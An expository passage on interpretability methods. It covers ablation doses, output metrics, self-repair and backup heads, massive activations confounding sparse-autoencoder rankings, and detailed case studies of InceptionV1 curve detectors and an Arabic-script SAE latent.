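Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. They use pairs of inputs with opposite correct answers. If a unit has activation a on the first input and a′ on the second, and c is the midpoint between them, then setting the unit to v on the first input is a dose of

λ = (v − c) / (a − c)

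Leaving the unit alone gives λ = 1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and patching in the value from the second input gives −1. For zero ablation, λ depends on the two activations. If they are 6 and 2, the midpoint c is 4 and λ = (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2, so zero ablation moves the unit further than patching does. If they are 4 and 0, λ is −1 and zero ablation is identical to patching. A researcher who sets the same unit to zero on many inputs therefore intervenes with a different strength on each.

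### The choice of output and inputs

Different measures of the output can make the same change look large or small. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and an ablation lowers the right word's lead by 2 logits. If the lead falls from 8 to 6, the word's probability barely changes, from 99.97% to 99.75%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%. Accuracy stays the same in the first case but drops from 100% to 0% in the second, because the model now prefers the wrong word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends using several measures, at least one of them roughly linear in the logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures and different ways of altering the prompt could lead to different interpretations of the same model.

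The effect of removing a feature depends just as much on the inputs. Setting a latent for Arabic text to zero will not change the model's outputs on English prompts, even if the model needs that latent to read Arabic.

### Reading the direct effect from the weights

Researchers can estimate part of a unit's effect without intervening. A language model computes the logit of each word by taking the dot product of its final state with a vector for that word. The *logit lens* applies this last step to an earlier part of the network. For a unit with activation a and output direction d, the direct push on word t is

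a · (d · u_t)

where u_t is the vector for the word. This is the same calculation as a virtual weight between two latents, with a word in place of the later latent. For example, suppose that d is (2, 1), the vector for "true" is (1, 0) and the vector for "false" is (−1, 0.5). At an activation of 3, the unit adds 6 to the logit of "true" and subtracts 4.5 from that of "false". Calculating this for every word gives a list of the words that the unit promotes and suppresses.

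The logit lens does not account for what happens between a unit and the logits. Later layers can amplify the unit's output, cancel it or use it for something else, and the model rescales its final state before computing the logits. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct readings become less reliable for units further from the model's output.

The researchers also tested how well such lists predict a unit's role. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. In each model, the researchers used the weights to find directions that promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity, then replaced each direction's activation with its value on the opposite statement. One or two neurons per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Many of the other directions had equally clear word lists but had no effect or pushed the model towards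 the wrong answer. An intervention is therefore still needed to learn how a unit affects the model's answer, even when the list shows which words it promotes or suppresses.

### Removing single units from image classifiers

The choice of output was central to an early dispute about whether interpretable units matter. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit in an image classifier was for one class:

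selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and measured the network's overall performance. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In networks for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising their preferred inputs, might be misleading.

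They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A curve detector would score low on this measure even if it responded only to curves, because curves appear in many classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that overall accuracy had hidden the effects of removing single units. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its effect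 on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good guide to its largest effect on any single class.

Bau and colleagues reported a similar result in a different network for scenes. They tested how well it could tell ski resorts from other places, where guessing would be right half of the time. The four units whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to a course page by two researchers, Feucht and Bau (2024), *Neuron Interpretation*, removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. Removing larger sets had these effects:

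| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on others, so chance differences in the ranking can't explain the result. A network would also plausibly use snow to recognise a ski resort, which adds to the evidence that the unit detects snow.

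Later experiments tested whether networks need selective units at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases it impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does help at the start of training. These results concern what a network has to learn, so a network that could have managed without a snow unit may still rely on the one it has.

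### Why no effect is weak evidence

Removing a unit can have no effect even when the network uses it. Suppose y = max(A, B) and units A and B are both at 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither.

GPT-2 small should continue the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the right name to the output, and its logit is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

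Testing every combination of units would take far too long, so Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a unit grows once a known set of units is gone:

growth = effect with the set removed − effect in the intact model

With A as the known set in the example above, the growth for B is 1 − 0 = 1, while for an unrelated unit it is 0. In GPT-2, this score ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the original three. The ranking put some non-backup heads above the backups, and the method can only find backups for units that a researcher already knows about.

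Models also compensate on text other than this sentence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have trained a network to work around missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested single attention heads in models of several sizes and families, comparing each head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with the drop in that logit after resample ablation. If the direct contribution is 1 and the logit falls by only 0.4, the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. Many heads in later layers showed some compensation, but it was usually incomplete.

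### What compensates for an ablation

Compensation can come from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, a language model normalises its final state by dividing it by a measure of its size. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 4, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the first entry grows from 0.6 to 1 although no unit has responded to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that earlier work attributed part of the compensation to rescaling, but in their own experiments rescaling explained at most 4.5% of what they examined.

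They argue that most compensation comes from units that were already opposing the removed signal. In their true-or-false task, they varied the dose λ on the one or two neurons that carried the verdict and measured how much each later unit supported the right answer. Its contribution followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. If b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, so it pushes against the right answer. At λ = 0, where the signal is gone, it contributes +0.5. The unit responds to the signal in the same way throughout, but someone who compared only these two points might think it had switched on to repair the damage.

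Of 81 later directions in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at doses not used to fit them, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the doses lay within the range of natural activations, and the response levelled off beyond that range. The high share of counterweights may also be specific to directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

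This account differs from that of Gong and colleagues, who look for backup heads that do little until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues were able to test ten heads in GPT-2's name task, and found that seven followed a straight line. All seven were counterweights. Some heads thought to be dormant may therefore have been active all along, but others could still be real backups, like B in max(A, B).

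Ablation measures a unit's total effect, including how the rest of the network reacts. Suppose a unit adds 4 to an output, and another unit responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first unit removes both contributions, so the output falls by 3. That is the correct total effect, but it underestimates the unit's direct effect of 4.

### Why a large effect can mislead

Zero ablation can have a large effect because it gives a later unit an input that the unit never normally receives. Suppose a unit's activation h always lies between 6 and 10 on natural inputs, and a later unit computes ReLU(5 − h). The later unit is then never active, so it plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Setting h to 0 raises the later unit to 5, which may change the output a great deal. Replacing h with any value between 6 and 10 would leave the later unit at zero.

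*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports tentative evidence that some ways of altering prompts also produce abnormal behaviour. An effect that appears only when the feature is set to zero is more likely to be an artefact, so it helps to compare several replacement values.

An ablation can also disturb something that many units share. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this can distort the usual way of choosing which SAE latents to study. They trained SAEs with different random seeds on a middle layer of each of ten language models. In each SAE, they ranked the latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when a latent was set to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs with other seeds. In GPT-2, the top-ranked latents reappeared less often than random ones. About 47 of the top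 50 had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

This seems to conflict only partly with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents matter more to the model's predictions, because Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over whole dictionaries. The reversal mainly affects the top-ranked latents, from which researchers usually choose the ones they study.

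### One dominant direction

The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that language models produce on certain tokens. Because of them, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the layers that Delisle and Tan studied. An SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the dominant part of a layer's state is (10, 0, 0). One SAE may represent it with latents along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), each with an activation of 5. Their second entries cancel, and the sum is (10, 0, 0). Another SAE may represent it equally well with latents along (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The cosine between a latent from the first SAE and one from the second is only 0.5, so they would count as unrelated under a threshold of 0.7.

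Removing (1, 1, 0) from the first SAE leaves (5, −5, 0). This halves the dominant part and introduces a −5 in the second entry. To find out which error caused the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. In the example, this gives (10, −5, 0). In four models, this partial removal caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. The large effects therefore came mostly from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE, so they are weak evidence about whether the latent represents a feature that the model uses.

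A proposed repair called *bypass* subtracts the dominant direction from the activations, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the direction back before the later layers run. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared with another seed rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With an existing SAE, a researcher can instead leave out latents that point partly along the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this excluded about 2% of the latents, and 77.5% of the new top 50 reappeared. The average effect of the new top 50 was about an eighth that of the original 50.

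The problem also depends on the SAE's training objective. TopK SAEs limit how many latents are active but not how large their activations are. Representing the dominant direction with latents that partly cancel takes more total activation than using one latent along it. Penalising total activation in GPT-2's SAEs raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction accuracy. The two Gemma models in the study, where the dominant direction was weaker, did not have the problem.

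Changing the replacement value helped in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with a random one only where the latent was already active. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then reappeared, even without bypass, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did.

They also tested whether the repaired rankings identified better latents for changing behaviour. They chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". An attempt counted as a success only if changing the subject switched the verb and changing another noun did not. The success rate with the original rankings was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out latents along the dominant direction raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. The repair removes misleading candidates, but a latent that reappears across seeds and has a large average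 effect may still fail to change behaviour on a particular task.

### How many latents have an effect

Ablating every latent in a large dictionary takes a separate run for each one, so researchers often estimate the effects with *attribution patching*, which uses the gradient:

effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every latent at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between a and a′, so it can fail when a′ is far from a.

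Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used this method to count latents with a causal effect in seven SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs ranged from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents:

| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Latents active on at least some text | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
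| Latents above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of the smallest SAE's latents would pass, which fixed the starting count at 328. From there, the count grew much more slowly than the number of active latents. Feature splitting may be part of the reason. If a latent with a large effect splits into two with smaller effects, both can fall below the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suggest that this is why the count dropped to 171 in the third-smallest SAE before rising again.

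The result also depends on the threshold. The criterion, set in advance, was that the count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds, but this held at only three. At the two loosest, the count grew 12-fold and 21-fold. An appendix reports less than fivefold growth even at a quarter of the original threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth at three tenths of it.

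A latent above the threshold may not have a large effect under another intervention. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching on 1,000 latents, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. The number of latents above the threshold also partly reflects how often latents are active. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the SAE's trained encoder with a random one, nearly every latent became active at some point, and 3,040 passed the threshold instead of 328.

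The choice of prompts made an even larger difference. Earlier researchers had identified 56 latents in a smaller model, Pythia-70M, that were involved in making verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka ran their method on sentences from that task, the 5% of latents with the highest scores included 55 of the 56. On general text, the method recovered only 4% of the 56.

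## Two features examined with every kind of evidence

Each method described so far has gaps that another can fill, so the case for a feature is stronger when researchers test the same unit in several ways. They have done this in unusual depth for curves in the image classifier InceptionV1 and for Arabic script in a small language model from Anthropic.

### Seven arguments for the curve detectors

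The main curve detectors in InceptionV1 are ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

| Argument | What the researchers did | Part of the claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Synthesised images that excite each unit | Causality |
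| Dataset examples | Examined photographs at many levels of activation | Purity |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, lines and corners | Causality and generality |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and recorded the whole family | Family |
| Implementation | Read the weights from earlier units | Causality and purity |
| Use | Read the weights to later units | Use |
| Hand-built circuit | Set weights by hand to detect curves | Whether the account of the implementation is right |

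None of the arguments is specific to curves, so Olah and colleagues present them as a general toolkit. They conclude that curves make these units fire, that each unit responds to a different orientation, and that anything else that makes them fire is rare or has a weaker effect.

### From synthesised images to photographs

Images synthesised to excite the detectors always contained curves, even when the researchers added a diversity term. The units are therefore unlikely to be like the cat-and-car neuron, which responds about equally to unrelated things. But synthesised images show only what activates a unit most strongly, so something else could still activate it more weakly.

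To examine the rest of the range, the researchers focused on unit 379 in the layer, written 3b:379. It was active in 11% of cases, and its average sum before the ReLU was about −200. They sampled photographs at random from many levels of this sum, including negative ones. The highest sums came from curves that looked like the synthesised images, and weakly positive sums from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Near zero, most photographs contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative sums came from curves rotated further.

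Many of the photographs with the highest activations showed clocks, so the unit could have been a clock detector. The researchers used attribution to find which part of each photograph mattered. Before the ReLU, each unit in the previous layer contributes exactly its activation times its weight. For each photograph, they then synthesised an image that excited the earlier units in proportion to the size of their contributions, positive or negative. These images showed that the curves in the photographs, such as the rim of a clock, caused the activation.

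### Labelling photographs without seeing the activations

A researcher who knows that a photograph strongly activated a curve detector may see a curve in it more readily. To avoid this bias, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 800 images without seeing the unit's activations. The images came in equal numbers from successive ranges of activation, each 100 wide. He sorted them into four groups:

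- *Curve*: a curve near the preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
- *Imperfect curve*: a similar curve with a clear defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
- *Opposing curve*: a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.
- *Unrelated*: no curve.

The four groups had clearly different activations, and strong activations were highly specific to curves. Cammarata had labelled many of the images with weaker activations as unrelated, but the researchers found subtle curves in many of these when they looked at the attributions. Cammarata had also struggled to judge faint curves, because looking at hundreds of curves in a row produced afterimages. The researchers therefore suggested that the unit detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

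That explanation is plausible, but the attributions are weak evidence for it. The earlier units that feed a curve detector mostly detect lines and smaller curves, so a picture of their contributions will tend to look like a curve whatever is in the photograph. The researchers also already knew the images had activated the unit when they looked for these curves. A better test would have other people label the same images without knowing the activations.

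### Weighting images by how strongly they activate the unit

Simply counting images makes the unit look much less like a curve detector. It is inactive in 89% of cases, and most of its activations are weak. Strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each activation level occurs. Even most images labelled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all.

Labelling errors could explain part of this. Suppose 8,900 of 10,000 images leave a unit inactive, and someone mislabels 1% of them as curves. These 89 mislabelled images could easily outnumber the real curves that activate the unit strongly. The researchers therefore did not publish a figure for the unit's sensitivity.

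Instead, they measured how much each group contributed to the unit's expected activation, which is its average over the dataset. If a fraction p_b of images falls in activation range b, the average activation in that range is a_b, and a fraction f_b of the labelled images there show curves, the share from curves is

share = Σ_b p_b a_b f_b / Σ_b p_b a_b

For example, suppose 900 unrelated images each activate a unit at 10, and 100 images of curves each activate it at 200. The curve images make up 10% of the active images but account for 20,000 of the total activation of 29,000, or 69%.

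The researchers preferred this measure because a later unit receives the activation multiplied by a weight, so an activation of 200 contributes 20 times as much as an activation of 10. Strong activations may matter even more because some layers pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the expected activation. The researchers considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. But 45% is a lot to explain that way, and the estimate depends on one person's labels. A second function that contributed a few per cent would be hard to detect with this method.

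### Drawn curves and near misses

Photographs contain few clear curves and come without measurements of radius or angle, so the researchers wrote a program to draw curves of varying radius and orientation. These simple drawings activated 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average in the dataset. They contained no clocks or wheels, so a curve alone is enough to excite the unit.

The unit responded across a wide range of radii but a much narrower range of orientations. Tightly curved lines activated it over more orientations than nearly straight ones, as expected, because a tight curve turns through more directions and a full circle contains all of them. Changing the drawing's colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim of generality.

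Straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. This might be expected, since a curve approaches a straight line as its radius grows, but it could also mean that the unit detects any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. The unit responded when one of the lines ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response rose with each stage. The unit therefore responds to angles, but more strongly to curves.

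In the same drawings, barely visible changes in radius or orientation could move the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile and expected worse cases among images that vary in more than these two ways. A graph of average responses can therefore look smooth even when a detector makes large errors on individual images.

Oddly, short lines perpendicular to a curve also increase the unit's response. The researchers called this *combing* and found it in curve detectors from many networks. It may help the unit respond to wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds the detector. They favoured neither explanation. Either way, "curve" is a good but incomplete description of what the unit responds to.

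### Handing over to the next unit in the family

Tuning curves for the whole family show how the detectors divide up the orientations. The researchers took photographs that activated one detector, rotated them in small steps, and recorded all the detectors at each step. As the first detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from detectors for clocks or wheels.

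Tests with drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations the detectors covered. The same layer contains *double curve detectors*, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps. But responding to two orientations makes these units look polysemantic, so counting them as part of the family weakens the claim that each orientation has its own detector.

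A later paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), suggests that the missing detectors exist as directions rather than neurons. Gorton trained an SAE on the branch of the layer that contains the curve detectors, then tested its latents on drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that those neurons don't cover.

The SAE also split one double curve detector mainly into three latents: one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the SAE. In SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the double latent's maximum activation fell and the two single latents' maximum activations rose, which fits this suspicion. The study is an early report of selected examples, so it doesn't show how completely the latents cover the circle. But it suggests that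 the original gaps came partly from treating each neuron as a unit.

### How the network builds a curve detector

The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing the right photographs or drawings. The detectors in mixed3b take their main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights from an early detector with a similar orientation form a curve in the 5 × 5 grid. The later unit therefore detects small pieces of curve, each along the tangent at its point. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

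If the later unit has a different preferred orientation, the pattern of weights is rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call this property *equivariance*. If these units didn't detect curves, it would be an odd coincidence that their weights form rotated copies of a curve.

This interpretation has two gaps. The published grids show the product of two sets of weights, leaving out a ReLU between them. The researchers also didn't know the purpose of many small connections. They found no sign of a second cause of activation among the larger weights, but the small weights could still add up to a rare second cause.

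### A circuit with weights set by hand

If the researchers had understood the algorithm correctly, they should have been able to write it themselves. Olah built a replacement circuit from scratch, and Cammarata extended it. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at those in the original network. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters and works in stages:

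1. Filters detect edges at particular orientations.
2. The next units combine these edges into rough lines.
3. The rough lines feed units for cleaner lines and for small, early curves.
4. The final units combine the lines and early curves into larger curves.

Each stage contains rotated copies of nearly the same unit. Someone who understands one copy can derive the others by rotation, which Shah says reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

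*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial units with the real ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves the way the real units do, and few other interpretations of a neural network have passed such a demanding test.

However, the copy was less robust to colours and textures than the original. Tests on the drawn curves could not reveal this difference because the curves varied mainly in the two properties the researchers had designed the circuit to handle. Some of the original weights must help the detectors cope with the variety of real photographs, and the hand-built circuit doesn't explain how.

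### Later shapes and other networks

Units in the next layer combine the outputs of curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. For example, curve detectors of different orientations should excite a circle detector from the corresponding places around the circle. Olah and colleagues report that the weights follow the expected patterns. This shows that later units use the curve signal in a sensible way, but measuring how much the final classification depends on that signal would require an ablation.

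The next layer also contains a unit that is hard to label. In tests with drawn curves, unit 406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which is confusing. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles. The drawn curves did not include that shape, so those tests alone would have made the unit look like an untidy curve detector.

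Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers, and in networks trained on photographs of places. They call this evidence anecdotal, since they had not yet compared the networks systematically. Finding the same pattern of weights in each network would be stronger evidence than finding similar responses, because units that detect different things can still be highly correlated.

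### A latent for Arabic script

In the second case, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of a one-layer transformer's MLP, which has 512 neurons. One latent, A/1/3450, responds to text in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which share a script, so the hypothesised feature is the script rather than the Arabic language.

Bricken and colleagues set out to show that the latent is specific to the script, is sensitive to it, has suitable effects on the output, doesn't correspond to a single neuron, and resembles a latent in another model. These claims overlap with the five parts described at the beginning, but the researchers put less emphasis on separating the script from things that accompany it. An Arabic sentence written in the Latin alphabet would be a useful near miss because it keeps the language and the subject but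 removes the script.

### A program that recognises Arabic script

Measuring specificity and sensitivity requires knowing which tokens are in Arabic script. No one could label tens of millions of tokens by hand, so Bricken and colleagues wrote a program to do it. They call the program's score a *proxy* for the feature. For a string s, it is

score = log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]

The score is positive if the string is more common in Arabic script than in text generally. By Bayes' rule, it equals

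score = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

This version is easy to calculate because Unicode gives Arabic characters their own ranges of code numbers. If all the characters in a string are in those ranges, the program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1; otherwise, it sets it to 10⁻¹⁰. For tokens that contain only part of a character, the program uses the fraction of their occurrences that belong to Arabic script.

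Suppose P(Arabic) is 0.0013. With natural logarithms, a fully Arabic string scores log(1 / 0.0013), or about 6.6. A string containing a Latin letter scores about −16.4. A partial character that belongs to Arabic script half the time scores about 6.0. Earlier text can also affect a latent, so the program scores several strings of different lengths that end at the current token and keeps the highest score.

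Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, more than 600 times its 0.13% share of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 25% of tokens when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. As with the curve detector, the weakest activations were the least specific, but most of the latent's total activation came from Arabic script.

Sensitivity was less complete. In one random sample, A/1/3450 was inactive on all five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. A/1/3450 usually responds only to the second, while a different latent responds to the first. This is an example of feature splitting, so the SAE as a whole covers the script better than this latent does.

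Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy, reduced to a yes-or-no label, was 0.74. This figure combines sensitivity, specificity and the strength of the activations, so it doesn't measure how often the latent missed Arabic script. Every error by the proxy also counts as an error by the latent. For example, the proxy labels punctuation in an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic if other scripts use it too.

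The effect of such errors is clearer in three other latents that Bricken and colleagues tested with similar programs. One responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew script, and one to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Feature | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest latent in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
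| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The base64 proxy also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which use some of the same characters but have their own latent. Bricken and colleagues think this explains most of the low correlation. The DNA proxy rejects sequences with spaces in them, although the latent correctly responds to these. A low score may therefore reflect flaws in the program more than flaws in the latent, even for features that a short program can define.

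### Effects on the predicted text

An SAE is trained without regard to how the activations affect the output, so it could find a pattern in the text that the model never uses. If a latent's effects on the output match its label, those effects are independent evidence for the label.

Bricken and colleagues first examined the latent's direct effect on each token's logit. Most of these effects were close to zero, but they were positive and much larger for a small, separate group of tokens, mostly Arabic characters and parts of them. In a one-layer model, only a rescaling step comes between the MLP and the output, so measuring direct effects is more reliable than in a deep network.

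The direct effects could still overstate the latent's importance. They might be too small to matter at normal activations, or other parts of the model might suppress the same tokens wherever the latent is active. The effects were also calculated using an approximation of the rescaling step, which might be inaccurate. The researchers therefore set the latent to zero throughout a passage and measured the change in the model's predictions.

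Without the latent, the model was worse at predicting Arabic script and better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. These effects were larger where the latent had been more active. In another test, the researchers gave the model a list of the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed activation. The model then generated text that matched the latent's label instead of continuing the list.

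As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix of the trained model and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to single tokens. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretations for them. This result, together with the effects on the output, makes it unlikely that the Arabic latent reflects only a pattern in the data.

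### Single neurons and a second model

To check whether the SAE had simply found an Arabic neuron, the researchers looked for Arabic script in the 20 strongest examples of every neuron in the layer. Only one neuron had any, in a single example. Of its other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

The latent's direction also involves many neurons. Twenty-seven have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest by magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a very small part. The same neuron is also the closest to the Hebrew latent, which fits superposition, since different languages seldom occur together. A researcher studying only neurons would almost certainly have missed the Arabic feature.

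The second model had the same architecture and training data but a different random seed. The researchers trained a separate SAE on it, using activations from different text, and looked for the latent whose activations were most correlated with those of A/1/3450. That latent, B/1/1334, had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. It also responded to Arabic script and was, if anything, more specific than A/1/3450 at weak activations.

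However, the two latents' direct effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents strongly raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but their effects on all other tokens were small and mostly unrelated. These other tokens dominate the correlation because there are so many of them. Suppose that two latents both add 5 to the logits of the same 1% of tokens, and that each latent also adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every token's logit. The correlation between their effects is then only about 0.20.

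Bricken and colleagues attribute the small effects to interference from superposition. They cite a more extreme pair of latents whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose logit effects correlated negatively. Both respond to the abbreviated name of a scientific journal in citations and promote the full stop that comes next. To compare only the relevant effects, the researchers multiplied each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually followed. This measure agreed well with the similarity of the activations.

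### Why these features were easier to test than most

Researchers can define both features precisely. A curve has a radius and an orientation, and a character is either in an Arabic range of Unicode or not. Researchers can also produce as many examples as they need and check them automatically.

Both features were also easier to study because of the networks they are in. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the image, so the researchers could trace them back to the pixels, and the ten detectors are nearly identical except for rotation. The Arabic latent is in a one-layer model, so it affects the output almost directly.

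Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these features because they were easier to analyse. They note that it would be hard to define a simple proxy for some others, such as a feature for text about fantasy games. The two case studies therefore show how strong the evidence for one feature can be, but not how many features could pass the same tests.

Even in these favourable conditions, the researchers spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to understand in a week. They thought the main function of such a family was usually clear at a glance, so much of that time went into testing an interpretation they already had.

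### Which steps become costly for abstract features

Sensitivity may be the hardest measurement to extend, because a researcher has to find the property even where the unit is inactive. If text about fantasy games were as rare as Arabic script, a random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain only about 13 relevant ones. At ten seconds per token, one person would need nearly 13 years without a break to label 40 million tokens. A language model could do the labelling, but its mistakes would affect the result, as the flaws in the base64 program did.

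Constructing inputs also becomes harder. A three-dimensional model of a dog's head takes far more work to make than a drawing of a curve. Varying the breed requires more models, and each must look realistic enough for the network to respond to it as it would to a photograph. For fantasy games, a researcher would have to compare separate passages and decide which differences between them matter.

Building a replacement by hand is even harder, because it requires a full understanding of how the network computes the feature. Rotational symmetry made this much simpler for curves. In his summary of the work, Shah wondered what the equivalent would be in language, and whether such symmetries are common in neural networks or specific to vision.

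Collecting examples, synthesising images and removing a unit are still relatively easy, and take about the same effort whatever the unit represents. Olah and colleagues also expected arguments from the weights to remain easy to apply to abstract features. In InceptionV1, for example, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over three layers before later units combine them. But this account depends on correct labels for the eye, snout and fur features that feed the pathways. Reading weights is also harder in language models.

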